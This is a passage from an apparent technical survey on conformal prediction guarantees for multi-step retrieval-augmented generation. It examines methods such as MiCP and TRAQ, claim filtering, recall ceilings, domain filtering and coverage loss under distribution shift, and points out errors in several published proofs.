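Some questions need several searches, with later queries that depend on earlier results. To answer "When was the director of the 1954 film *A Star Is Born* born?", a model can search for the film, read that George Cukor directed it, and then search for Cukor's date of birth. If the first search returns the 1976 film, which Frank Pierson directed, the second may retrieve Pierson's biography, and the generator will then give Pierson's date of birth, which is well supported by the retrieved text but doesn't answer the question.

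A pipeline may also vary the number of searches, stopping after one on an easy question and running three on a hard one, depending on the passages and answers it has so far. The guarantees in earlier sections do not cover a choice among several stopping points.

### Why separate guarantees do not add up

As with two stages, the chance that two searches both find their evidence depends on how often their failures coincide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with two steps that depend on the same flip of a fair coin, so each succeeds half the time. If both need heads, the run succeeds half the time, but if one needs heads and the other tails, it never does. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, they found that a step was more likely to succeed when all the earlier steps had succeeded.

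A union bound over the searches covers every such case, but stopping early adds another difficulty. Suppose a pipeline builds an answer set after each of three searches, and each set misses the correct answer for 10% of questions. If the pipeline always stopped after the second search, its coverage would be 90%. But a rule that stops when the generator seems confident may stop more often after searches that leave the generator confidently wrong. In the worst case, the three sets miss on different questions and the rule stops at the set that missed whenever there is one, so coverage is 70%.

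*C-GRPO* (2026) proves that with M possible stopping points and an error rate of δ at each, the error rate at the chosen point is at most Mδ. To keep that rate at or below δ, each point can have an error rate of at most δ/M. For 90% coverage over three turns, each turn's set needs 96.7% coverage. With 300 calibration questions, this moves each threshold from the 271st smallest score to the 291st.

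Zhu and colleagues calibrate a retrieval target for each search their agents make, but not for the whole run. Their pipeline adds documents in order of rank until their combined relevance probability reaches a calibrated threshold, with a coverage target of 80%. If two searches succeeded independently at that rate, both would find their evidence only 64% of the time. The calibration queries also differ from the ones the agents write in use, because DeepSeek-V3.2 produced many of them by splitting longer questions into parts.

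Setting a stricter target for each search did not help on questions that need several searches. With Qwen2.5-3B, raising the target from 80% to 95% increased the average number of documents from 3.4 to 4.8, but accuracy on these questions fell from 32.8% to 23.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional irrelevant text.

### How MiCP decides when to stop

Zhou and colleagues published MiCP, short for Multi-Turn Language Models with Conformal Prediction, in April 2026. It divides the error budget among the turns in advance so that the pipeline can stop early on some questions. Each turn has four steps:

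1. The retriever returns ten passages, and a calibrated filter removes those with low relevance scores.
2. The generator writes 15 answers from the remaining passages, and a program groups them by meaning.
3. The program measures how widely the answers are spread.
4. If the spread is below the threshold for this turn, the pipeline stops. Otherwise, it searches again, up to three turns in total.

The passage filter has its own error budget of 0.10. A gold passage may turn up in several searches with different scores, so calibration uses its highest score across turns. MiCP pools these scores across questions and sets the cutoff so that about 10% of them fall below it. The filter therefore has the weakness of pooled calibration described earlier. Its guarantee also doesn't cover gold passages that no search returned.

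The measure of spread is normalised entropy. If answer j accounts for a share f_j of the 15 responses, the entropy is

H = −(1 / ln 15) × Σ f_j ln f_j.

H is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when all of them differ. If 12 responses give one date and 3 give another, H is 0.18. If three dates get 5 responses each, H is 0.41.

To set the threshold for turn t, MiCP takes the calibration questions that are still running and have not yet produced a correct answer. It places the threshold so that only a share α_t of them have entropy below it. The budget α_t is therefore the permitted rate of stopping too soon. Stopping on a question that already has a correct answer does no harm at this step.

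The turn budgets must satisfy

Σ (1 − c_t) α_t ≤ (1 − c) α, summed over all turns,

where c_t is the share of the questions still running that are answerable at turn t, and c is the share of all questions with a correct answer at any turn. Suppose α is 0.10 and c is 0.60. The right-hand side is then 0.04, so the pipeline may stop too soon on at most 4% of all questions. If 1 − c_t is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 at the three turns, budgets of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02 use 0.036 of this.

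MiCP then calibrates the final answer set. For each calibration question where the pipeline produced a correct answer before stopping, it records that answer's highest share of responses at any turn. It then sets a cutoff that excludes about the lowest 10% of these shares. In the example, the cutoff excludes the correct answer for at most another 6% of all questions, which brings the total missed to at most 10%. The final set contains every answer that reached the cutoff at any turn before the stop. If the pipeline used all its turns, MiCP adds the label "Can't Answer".

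### What MiCP guarantees

With probability at least 1 − α, the final set should meet whichever of these conditions applies:

- If the generator would sample a correct answer at any of the turns, the set contains it.
- If none of the sampled answers would be correct, the set contains "Can't Answer".

This is much weaker than a guarantee of a correct answer. If the generator never samples a correct answer for 40% of questions, MiCP can meet a 90% target with a correct answer in only half of its sets. Even if the passage filter removed all the evidence for a question, "Can't Answer" would still count as a success, so the filter's budget does not have to be subtracted from α.

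Every question that uses all its turns receives the label "Can't Answer" in its prediction set, even if the set contains a correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the pipeline used all three turns for every question, so every set included the label. The label is not the same as abstention, because the set may also contain many wrong answers.

### Whether the proof works for a finite sample

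The division into 4% and 6% works if MiCP uses the exact answerability rates and quantiles. It has to estimate them from a few hundred questions, and the proof does not fully account for this estimation.

MiCP's quantile formula is slightly wrong. For a cutoff that excludes low scores, the ranking argument justifies using the score at rank (n + 1)α, rounded down. MiCP uses the (n − 1)α/n quantile, which under the usual definition is the score at rank (n − 1)α, rounded up. With 300 scores and α = 0.10, both formulas give rank 30. With 186 scores, the correct rank is 18 but MiCP's is 19, which gives an error rate of 19/187, or 10.2%, above the 10% target.

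The difference matters more when few questions are left. Suppose 80 questions still have no correct answer and the turn's budget is 0.01. The correct rule gives rank 0, so the pipeline should never stop at this turn. MiCP's formula selects the lowest of the 80 entropies, so the chance of stopping too soon is 1/81, or 1.2%.

The proof also treats the estimated rates c and c_t as exact. With 300 questions and a true c of 0.60, the estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which changes the total permitted error by about 0.3 points. MiCP also reuses the same calibration questions for successive thresholds. The first turn's threshold determines which of them reach the second turn and help set the next threshold. A new question was not used to set the first threshold, so it is no longer exactly exchangeable with the calibration questions that reach the second turn. A developer could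 avoid this by setting the stopping thresholds on separate questions.

These errors are probably small, but they make the guarantee approximate. Following the published stopping rule literally would cause a larger problem. Zhou and colleagues calculate the thresholds from entropy, which is low when the model is confident, but their rule for new questions compares those thresholds with the share of responses that give the most common answer, which is high when the model is confident. With a threshold of 0.20, the rule would end a run as soon as 3 of the 15 responses agreed, so nearly every run would end after one turn. Most of the measured runs were much longer, so the experiments presumably used entropy throughout.

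Another approach is to test complete stopping rules. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) does this for reasoning models, choosing the rule that uses the least compute among those that pass a statistical test of their risk. In a RAG pipeline, the developer would run each candidate rule on the calibration questions, count the failures and correct for the number of candidates, as BalanceRAG does. The developer would not need to estimate how many questions are answerable at each turn.

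### How much MiCP saved

For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues used 300 questions to choose the turn budgets, 300 for calibration and 300 for testing. Retention of gold passages stayed close to its target, and the final sets met their own target in nearly all cases. The table gives the average number of turns, then the average set size without and with early stopping. All figures are averages over targets from 75% to 95%.

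| Dataset | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.56 turns; 11.5 → 10.8 | 2.78 turns; 8.1 → 8.0 | 2.50 turns; 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Natural Questions | 2.62 turns; 21.2 → 19.6 | 2.84 turns; 9.7 → 9.4 | 3.00 turns; 5.8 → 5.8 |
| TriviaQA | 2.53 turns; 5.8 → 5.6 | 2.90 turns; 3.2 → 3.3 | 2.49 turns; 2.0 → 2.0 |
| MuSiQue | 2.71 turns; 42.0 → 43.3 | 2.80 turns; 25.5 → 24.9 | 2.87 turns; 25.1 → 19.6 |
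| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.78 turns; 8.6 → 7.3 | 2.55 turns; 8.9 → 9.1 | 2.29 turns; 4.2 → 4.0 |

Zhou and colleagues measured savings only in turns, not in tokens, time or money. Averaged over the five datasets, early stopping saved 19% of the turns with Qwen, 12% with GPT-4o-mini and 8% with Gemma. The largest saving was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates. They think the templates make it easier to tell which questions the model can answer.

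These figures come from budgets chosen with a score that rewards both short runs and stopping on the right questions. Choosing the budgets only to minimise turns raised the savings to 26%, 19% and 16%, and usually made the sets smaller.

Early stopping made the sets smaller in 10 of the 15 cases and larger in four. It keeps out wrong answers that later turns would have added, but it also gives the correct answer fewer chances to reach a high share of the responses. The calibrated cutoff may then fall and let in more wrong answers from each turn.

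### Filtering claims after several searches

A pipeline that produces longer text can keep its searches unchanged and filter the claims in its final answer. Two studies by the same researchers tested this with the claim filter from the previous section.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) uses a fixed loop of up to three searches. After each search, the language model rewrites the query using up to five of the retrieved documents. The loop ends early only if a search finds nothing new. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), the model reads the evidence after each search and either writes another query or finishes. It is also limited to three searches.

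The September study uses Conformal-RAG's claim score, which compares each passage with both the claim and the user's question. The October study changes this slightly, replacing the question with the query that first found the passage. Cukor's biography may not resemble a question about *A Star Is Born*, but it closely matches a search for Cukor's date of birth, so a correct claim drawn from it is less likely to be deleted under the second score. However, Pierson's biography would also score highly if the agent had searched for Pierson by mistake.

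The table shows the results at a 95% target. An answer is fully supported if the evidence supports every claim that remains.

| Searches | Model | Dataset | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Fixed loop | Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
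| Fixed loop | Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixed loop | GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| Fixed loop | GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| Fixed loop | GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| Agent | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| Agent | Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| Agent | Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |
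| Agent | GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Agent | GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| Agent | GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

In the September study, between 55.6% and 76.0% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. The filter raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but these rates count empty answers as successes. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, the rate was 97.2%, but 89.2% of the answers were empty. Only 8.0% of the questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer, and on Natural Questions only 6.1% did.

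The newer GPT-6 Luna had the same difficulty on Natural Questions. Few of its answers still had text after filtering. Among those that did, 89.1% were fully supported, compared with 65.3% before filtering. The support rates are a poor basis for comparing models, because each model labelled the claims in its own answers. The studies also don't show whether an agent is better than a fixed loop. With Llama, the agent's filtered answers kept text more often than the fixed loop's on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but less often on Natural Questions.

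#### The levels that 30 questions allow

With the 30 calibration questions that both studies used, and no ties, the only possible levels of average coverage are multiples of 1/31, or about 3.2 percentage points. Each target is rounded up to the next level:

| Target | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 80.6% |
| 85% | 27 | 87.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 90.3% |
| 92.5% | 29 | 93.5% |
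| 95% | 30 | 96.8% |

The filter with a 95% target effectively has a 96.8% target, which explains why the measured rates were mostly above 95%. With a 97% target, the threshold would be infinite and the filter would delete every claim.

Because of the rounding, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% moves the threshold from the second-worst calibration question to the worst. For the agent with Llama on HotpotQA, this reduced the share of answers with text from 72.2% to 38.7%. With 300 calibration questions, the possible coverage levels would be a third of a percentage point apart, and a 95% target would give 95.0% coverage.

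### Whole runs as calibration units

The claim-filtering studies calibrate on whole runs, so they do not need a separate guarantee for each search. A run includes the question, every query and passage, the decision to stop and the final answer. If the questions are exchangeable and the same fixed program processes each one separately, the runs are exchangeable too. The ranking argument then applies to any score computed in the same way from each run.

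Each run counts as one calibration example, however many searches it contains, and the searches within a run can depend on one another in any way. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind for risk control, allowing an agent's actions to depend on everything it has seen earlier in the run.

The nonconformity score can cover the steps of a run as well as its final answer. *ENCP* (2026), a method for agents that navigate from written directions, scores a whole run by the highest nonconformity score at any step, much as Kotte's joint method does for stages. A RAG pipeline could use the worst gold-passage score among the searches in a run.

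Opoku and Banahene instead give each step a risk score S_j between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into one value for the run, 1 − Π(1 − S_j). The pipeline accepts the run if this value is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, it searches again, abstains or passes the case to a person. As in a model cascade, the error budget limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not just accepted runs.

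In a simulation based on SQuAD questions, a run counted as failed if any step failed, even if the final answer was correct. Retrieval was made harder after calibration. With a target of 8%, a rule calibrated only on final answers then accepted failed runs in 31.7% of cases, while a rule calibrated on whole runs accepted almost none. The whole-run rule intervened in 68% of runs, compared with 45% for the final-answer rule. Part of the difference in accepted failures follows from the definition of failure, because the final-answer rule was never meant to limit retrieval failures. A user who cares only about the final answer can calibrate on its correctness, provided the calibration answers come from complete runs.

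Calibration runs must also come from the program that will be in use. MiCP's passage filter does not fully meet this condition, because its cutoff has to be set using runs made without it. Once the filter is on, it can remove a passage that would have suggested the next query, and later searches will then differ from those in calibration. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with a filter that discards unpromising actions during an agent's search. Its guarantee covers runs of the original program, not runs that the filter has changed. A developer can preserve the guarantee for the final answer by setting the passage filter's cutoff first and then calibrating the answer threshold on new runs with the filter on. A claim filter avoids the problem because it acts only after the run has ended.

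#### When to recalibrate

When a pipeline searches repeatedly, a new retriever changes the later queries, the number of searches and the final answer, so the developer has to repeat the whole run.

| Change | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| A new target for a filter that acts after the run | Take another threshold from the existing scores |
| Language model, prompt, stopping rule, passage filter or search limit | Rerun the calibration questions and recompute the threshold |
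| Search engine, index or other tool | Rerun the calibration questions and recompute the threshold |
| Documents in the corpus | Rerun the questions, and correct the labels if the facts or the evidence have changed |
| The kinds of questions users ask | Label new questions, run them and recompute the threshold |

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) likewise recommends recalibrating with fresh data after updating the agent. The developer can reuse the old questions if they were not used to train or choose the new version. Further training counts as an update, so a threshold calibrated on one version of a model does not carry over to the next.

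A pipeline's behavior can change without an update. A live web search may return different pages from one day to the next, and if an agent saves notes from one question to use on another, its runs depend on the order of the questions. The developer can prevent these changes by searching a fixed copy of the documents and clearing the notes between questions. If neither is possible, Opoku and Banahene suggest comparing current runs with the calibration runs. When only a few calibration runs resemble the current ones, the pipeline should abstain more often or pass cases to a person until the developer has collected new calibration runs.

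## When retrieval misses the evidence or returns irrelevant passages

Recalibration can restore a guarantee after the pipeline changes, but it cannot recover evidence that the retriever never finds. If the gold passage is outside the candidate pool, no threshold can include it, even one that keeps the whole pool. Irrelevant passages threaten coverage less. If they were as common in calibration as they are in use, the threshold already accounts for them, though they make the sets larger.

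### The recall ceiling

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ only on questions for which the gold passage was in the top 20 and at least one of the 30 responses generated from it was correct, as their theorem requires. A developer cannot screen users' questions this way, because checking either condition requires knowing the gold passage or the answer. Li, Hu and colleagues point out that several other methods for free-text answers also assume that sampling always produces a correct answer.

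The retriever that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on BioASQ shows how much the screening matters. It had a relevant passage in its top 20 for 75.7% of the 469 test questions. A 90% guarantee for those questions secures

0.757 × 0.90 = 68.1%

of all questions. Even a threshold that kept every passage in the pool could not raise coverage through the gold passage above 75.7%. The search was also fairly easy, because the corpus held only the 56,795 passages mentioned in BioASQ. A search of the whole biomedical literature would probably miss more.

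The 68% is a lower bound because the generator may know the answer from its training or find it in another passage. If this happens for a share s of the missed questions, coverage is at least 0.681 + 0.243s. The table sets s to the lowest and highest rates at which Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly from insufficient text.

| Missed questions the generator still answers | Coverage over all questions |
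|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| 35% | 77% |
| 62% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% |

To reach 90% overall, the pipeline would have to do as well without the gold passage as with it. These figures also depend on the generator always sampling a correct answer from the gold passage. If it failed for 5% of the questions with a gold passage in the pool, the floor would drop to 65%.

A retriever can appear to miss the evidence when it returns a passage that answers the question but that no annotator marked as gold. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined this on RECOR, a benchmark of conversations whose questions require reasoning. As the retrievers improved, the share of "no gold passage" labels that were right fell from 68% to 10%, and Qwen3-4B answered correctly from some of the falsely labelled results. A low hit rate can therefore make a good retriever look worse than it is, so it helps to read a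 sample of the misses before deciding how to repair them.

### Larger pools and infinite scores

The simplest fix is a larger candidate pool, which Li and colleagues recommend. Suppose the retriever finds the gold passage for 227 of 300 calibration questions, about the rate on BioASQ. A retrieval budget of 0.05 requires a finite score at rank 286, so the pool must grow until it contains at least 286 of the gold passages. The last ones to enter will have low similarity scores and will set the threshold for every question. If the pipeline then keeps 60 passages instead of 15, the generator has to write 1,800 responses per question instead of 450.

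Retrieving more documents can also make answers worse when the generator reads the passages together. *URAG* compares retrieving 10 documents with retrieving 500. With HyDE, which writes a hypothetical answer and searches for similar text, the larger search lowered accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 40% to 24%, and the average set grew from 3.69 to 3.83 options. With Fusion, which searches with several rewordings of the question, accuracy fell from 82% to 68% on code changes. But on CRAG's general questions, Fusion's accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%, and its sets shrank.

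If the pool stays at 20, the developer can give each missing gold passage an infinite score, as in the calibration of a complete pipeline. This keeps the developer from overstating the guarantee, though it doesn't recover any evidence. With 73 misses among 300 questions, the smallest usable retrieval budget is 74/301, or 24.6%. Adding an answer budget of 5% leaves a guarantee of about 70%.

Calibrating the final answers instead can support a higher guarantee. If the generator answers 36 of the 73 missed questions anyway, and never fails when the gold passage is in the pool, 37 infinite scores remain. The smallest usable budget for the whole pipeline is then 38/301, or 12.6%.

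*MiRD* (2026) separately bounds the chance that no sampled answer is correct and the chance that the threshold removes every correct answer that was sampled. If no sampled answer is correct for 12% of questions, and the threshold removes every correct answer for 5% of the rest, the total error is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 16.4%. Developers can compare the two sources of error to decide whether to improve the models or loosen the threshold.

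The developer can also limit the guarantee to questions the pipeline will probably be able to answer. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a correct answer will be among the samples. Calibration then uses only questions that the classifier accepts. If a share ρ of the accepted questions has no correct sample, Azizi proves that

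1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage among accepted questions ≤ 1 − ρ.

With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.15, coverage is between 75% and 85%. The same limit applies to any pipeline that builds its sets from sampled answers, although the experiments did not involve retrieval. Across 78 evaluations, coverage averaged 74% among accepted questions and 65% overall. The classifier therefore found easier questions but still accepted many that the model could not answer.

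### TRAQ's "I do not know"

Li and colleagues propose a different repair for questions that the generator cannot answer even with the gold passage. The final set should then include "I do not know". Their method has four steps:

1. Give GPT-3.5 each question with its gold passage, and record whether it produces a correct answer.
2. Train a classifier to predict this result from the question and the gold passage. The classifier was right for 95% of 1,725 test questions.
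3. Take the calibration questions that GPT-3.5 failed, and compute a threshold from the classifier's estimated probabilities of failure.
4. For a new question, add "I do not know" to the set if the estimated probability of failure is above the threshold.

A set succeeds if it contains a correct answer to an answerable question or "I do not know" for an unanswerable one. The proof averages the two cases:

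P(success) = P(correct answer in set | answerable) × P(answerable) + P("I do not know" in set | unanswerable) × P(unanswerable).

If each conditional probability is at least 1 − α, their weighted average is too, which proves the theorem. But the published proof has ≤ instead of ≥ at this step, so as printed it shows that the success rate is at most 1 − α, not at least. It also omits the conditions "answerable" and "unanswerable" from the two probabilities. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and the theorem holds if the developer calibrates the answerable case on answerable questions and the unanswerable case on unanswerable ones.

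The threshold in step 3 has a more serious error. The paper uses the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which is correct when scores should be low, but here a high score indicates failure and the label appears only above the threshold. With 300 failed questions and α = 0.10, the printed rule selects the 271st smallest probability, which only about 10% of new failures would exceed. The correct choice is the 30th smallest, which about 90% would exceed. The problem isn't visible in the lemma for this step because its printed formula contains no bound. Li and colleagues report that the label appeared at the required rates, so their program probably used the correct direction.

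Even the corrected theorem does not cover retrieval misses. It defines an unanswerable question as one that GPT-3.5 fails *with* the gold passage, so the 24.3% of BioASQ questions without a relevant passage in the pool remain outside the guarantee. The classifier also needs the gold passage as input, which the pipeline cannot identify in use. The pipeline could run the classifier on every passage it keeps and add the label if any passage triggers it. But most of those passages are irrelevant, so the label would probably appear in nearly every set.

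The guarantee also shares the weaknesses of MiCP's "Can't Answer" label. A set can count as successful without containing a correct answer, and a set can contain both the label and a correct answer.

### Predicting failure without the gold passage

A developer can extend the idea to retrieval misses by redefining "unanswerable" as any question for which the complete pipeline produces no correct answer. The classifier would use only information available when the pipeline is running, such as the question, the retrieved passages and their scores. If 73 of 300 calibration questions are unanswerable, a 90% target sets the threshold at the 7th smallest of their 73 failure probabilities. The label then appears for 67/74, or 90.5%, of new unanswerable questions on average.

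The classifier affects how often the label appears on answerable questions. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) uses the distribution of the retriever's scores to predict whether the passages contain the answer. The prediction takes less than a millisecond, and the pipeline can abstain before running the language model.

The highest similarity score alone is a poor signal of whether an answer will be correct. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested several signals on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right documents requires reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B answered from the top five documents, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The paper evaluated each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. The highest similarity score averaged 0.513 across retrievers, and a measure of the gaps among the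 top 25 scores averaged 0.573.

With one retriever, accuracy depended heavily on the signal used to select which questions to answer. About 65% of answers were correct when the pipeline answered every question. Accuracy fell to 39.1% when it answered only the 10% with the highest similarity scores, but rose to 76.8% when it selected the 10% by score gaps.

An average AUROC of 0.573 is still too low for a useful "I do not know" label. If the signal were normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, a threshold that flagged 90% of the wrong answers would also flag about 85% of the right ones. Calibration would achieve the target rate, but users would learn almost nothing from the label.

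### Why irrelevant passages enlarge sets

Irrelevant passages do not affect TRAQ's thresholds, which depend only on gold passages and the answers generated from them. An extra irrelevant passage can add wrong answers to the union but cannot remove a correct one. It lowers coverage only if it pushes the gold passage out of the top 20, which is a retrieval miss.

When retrieved passages are combined in one prompt, irrelevant ones can make correct answers less frequent among the model's responses. If the calibration prompts contain just as many irrelevant passages, calibration sets a looser threshold, which preserves coverage but lets in more wrong answers. The threshold would exclude too many correct answers if irrelevant passages became common only after calibration.

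*URAG* shows this effect in a test that added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones. Each cell gives the simplest pipeline's accuracy, coverage (90% target) and average set size.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Ten retrieved documents | Ten retrieved, ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX (Python) | 88%, 92%, 1.66 | 86%, 92%, 1.69 | 85%, 93%, 1.64 |
| LCA (code changes) | 21%, 91%, 4.64 | 76%, 93%, 2.46 | 22%, 92%, 4.47 |
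| DialFact (fact-checking) | 47%, 93%, 2.55 | 72%, 90%, 2.05 | 47%, 90%, 2.36 |

On LCA and DialFact, the irrelevant documents cancelled all or nearly all of the accuracy gain from retrieval, while coverage hardly changed. Such stable coverage would be very unlikely with thresholds calibrated on prompts without these documents, so the researchers presumably recalibrated with them included. Distraction may not be the only cause of the lost accuracy. At least one tested pipeline, Fusion, cuts its combined text to 4,000 tokens, so irrelevant documents may have displaced relevant ones.

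HyDE on LCA had the largest drop in coverage, from 91% to 84%. LCA has only 81 calibration and 82 test questions, which gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, so the drop is weak evidence of a real failure.

Even without added noise, retrieval did not always shrink the sets. The simplest pipeline produced smaller sets than the model alone on five of the benchmark's eight datasets and slightly larger sets on the other three. On HealthVer's health questions, retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 54% but also increased the average set size from 2.62 to 2.65 options.

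In a harsher test, the researchers replaced DialFact's documents with healthcare texts, so no search could find relevant evidence. With Llama-3.2-3B, the simplest pipeline chose the right option for only 24% of questions, compared with 46% in the ordinary DialFact test. Coverage was still 92%, because the sets contained an average of 2.62 of the three options. A multiple-choice pipeline can always cover the correct answer by adding options, so the recall ceiling does not apply to it. A free-text pipeline may have no correct answer to add if retrieval misses the relevant passage.

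### Distractors, hard negatives and a live pipeline

Jenkins and Cardei added random passages to their pools, but these may be easier to reject than real search errors, so they also tried "hard negatives", which are passages from other claims that BM25 ranked highly for the claim in question. The table gives results for support sets at a 90% target, with six passages added to each pool.

| Added passages | Coverage | Average set size | Share of set that was gold |
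|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.1% | 3.26 | 44.5% |
| Hard negatives | 92.1% | 3.58 | 43.3% |

Coverage is identical because adding passages changes neither the gold passages nor the threshold. For the same reason, it should also be 92.1% with no added passages, but Jenkins and Cardei report 90.2%. That run may have used a different sample of claims. The small increase in set size suggests that their scoring model filters out most passages that merely share words with a claim. Every pool contained its gold evidence, so the experiment does not measure how often a real search would miss it.

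They also ran a small live test. They turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, and BM25 retrieved eight passages per question from a corpus of 15,000. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions and split its answers into 194 claims. The researchers then applied the VitaminC thresholds unchanged, and Claude Fable 5 labelled which passages supported or contradicted each claim.

Retrieval returned no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims. The support set contained a supporting passage for 17 of the other 18, and the refutation set contained a contradicting passage for 35 of the 36 claims with contradicting evidence. Both rates are consistent with the 90% target, but 18 claims are too few to establish that the support set meets it, since the 95% interval for its rate runs from 74% to 99%.

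The verdicts were much worse. The program labelled 54.5% of the claims without support as "supported", and it did not abstain on any of the 142 claims that had no evidence either way. It abstains only when both sets are empty, and the lenient VitaminC threshold is likely to let in at least one of eight passages. Every claim in VitaminC also has evidence, so calibration did not test whether the sets would be empty when they should be.

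Abstention worked better on FEVER, another Wikipedia fact-checking dataset, where about a third of the claims have no evidence. After calibration on FEVER, the program abstained on 73% of these claims, and 73% of its abstentions were correct.

The live test does not measure how well BM25 retrieves evidence for factual claims. Of the 194 claims, 170 were statements about missing context, such as "the passages do not mention X", which a single passage can rarely support. A developer could remove these statements before checking the rest, but would then need to recalibrate on the remaining claims.

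### Limiting passages from the wrong domain

The methods so far accept irrelevant passages and adjust the sets. *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (Manoharan, 2026) instead limits how many passages come from the wrong subject. When a corpus covers several subjects, a search may return a nutrition abstract for a query about a scientific claim, for example. The paper's method, C3R, bounds the average share of such passages in the top ten results, with a separate bound for each domain.

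A test corpus that combines four datasets shows why separate bounds are needed. Without any control, 1.4% of the top ten results for finance queries came from the wrong domain, compared with 63% for queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The average over all queries was 28.7%, so a method that controlled only the average could leave the SciFact queries with mostly wrong-domain text.

C3R has to infer a query's domain, because users do not supply it. A classifier estimates domain probabilities for the query and for each document, and the program removes documents whose probabilities differ too much from the query's. Calibration sets the cutoff for each inferred domain. The share of wrong-domain passages for a true domain is then at most

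(1 − ρ) × a / (1 − π) + ρ,

where a is the limit for queries assigned to the domain, ρ bounds the share of the domain's queries that the classifier sends elsewhere, and π bounds the share of queries assigned to it by mistake. The final ρ allows for the worst case, in which a misclassified query receives only wrong-domain passages.

For finance, ρ is 0.03 and π is 0.02, so an internal limit of 0.12 gives a bound of 0.15. For SciFact, ρ is 0.23 and no cutoff can guarantee the requested 0.05, so C3R returns nothing for that domain. It also returns nothing for COVID-19 queries at a limit of 0.15. Only 0.6% of their results are from the wrong domain, but the 50 queries are too few to establish that the classifier is accurate.

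In 1,000 random recalibrations, C3R never exceeded a bound it had issued, while a method that controlled only the average exceeded the SciFact limit every time. The comparison favours C3R because returning nothing counts as a success. All 1,000 splits also came from the same queries, so the result shows stability more than performance on new data, as Manoharan acknowledges.

C3R can guarantee a looser limit of 0.40 for SciFact, but recall falls sharply. At that limit, the top ten contained only 12% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 39% at a limit of 0.60. Removing wrong-domain passages can therefore cause retrieval misses that no later threshold can repair. A developer who adds C3R to a RAG pipeline should count these new misses when calibrating the answers.

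The domain is also only a rough guide to relevance. In a test on US federal regulations, a language model judged 54% of the passages from the wrong section of the code to be harmless, because some rules apply across subjects. A passage from the right domain can also be irrelevant. An article about the 1976 version of *A Star Is Born* belongs to the same domain as one about the 1954 version, so C3R would keep both.

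## Poisoned passages and other changes after calibration

The irrelevant passages in the previous section were already present during calibration, so the thresholds accounted for them. After calibration, the corpus may gain documents, users may start asking about a new subject, the provider of a hosted model may update it, or an attacker may plant false passages. New questions then no longer resemble the calibration questions, and coverage can fall below its target.

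### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose all the calibration questions come from one distribution and later questions come from another at distance d. For any threshold, the probability that a correct output passes it changes by at most d. Therefore

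coverage after the change ≥ 1 − α − d.

If 5% of future questions are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, d is 0.05, and a 90% target still gives at least 85% coverage.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound, in which each calibration example can have its own distribution. For n independent examples, the loss of coverage is at most

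(2/(n + 1)) × Σ d_i,

where d_i is the distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the new example. The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps the new example with each calibration example in turn, and each swap moves two examples.

The actual loss of coverage is often much smaller than the bound allows. Suppose two topics each make up half of the calibration questions, and the harder one later rises to 64%. Then d is 0.14, and the bound guarantees only 76% coverage. But if the threshold covers 95% of the easier questions and 85% of the harder ones, coverage falls only from 90% to 88.6%. Coverage depends only on the scores, so questions on an entirely new subject don't reduce it if their scores have the same distribution as before. The developer needs labelled new questions to measure any of this, and with enough of them it is simpler to recalibrate. C-RAG's bound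 for a limited shift has the same difficulty.

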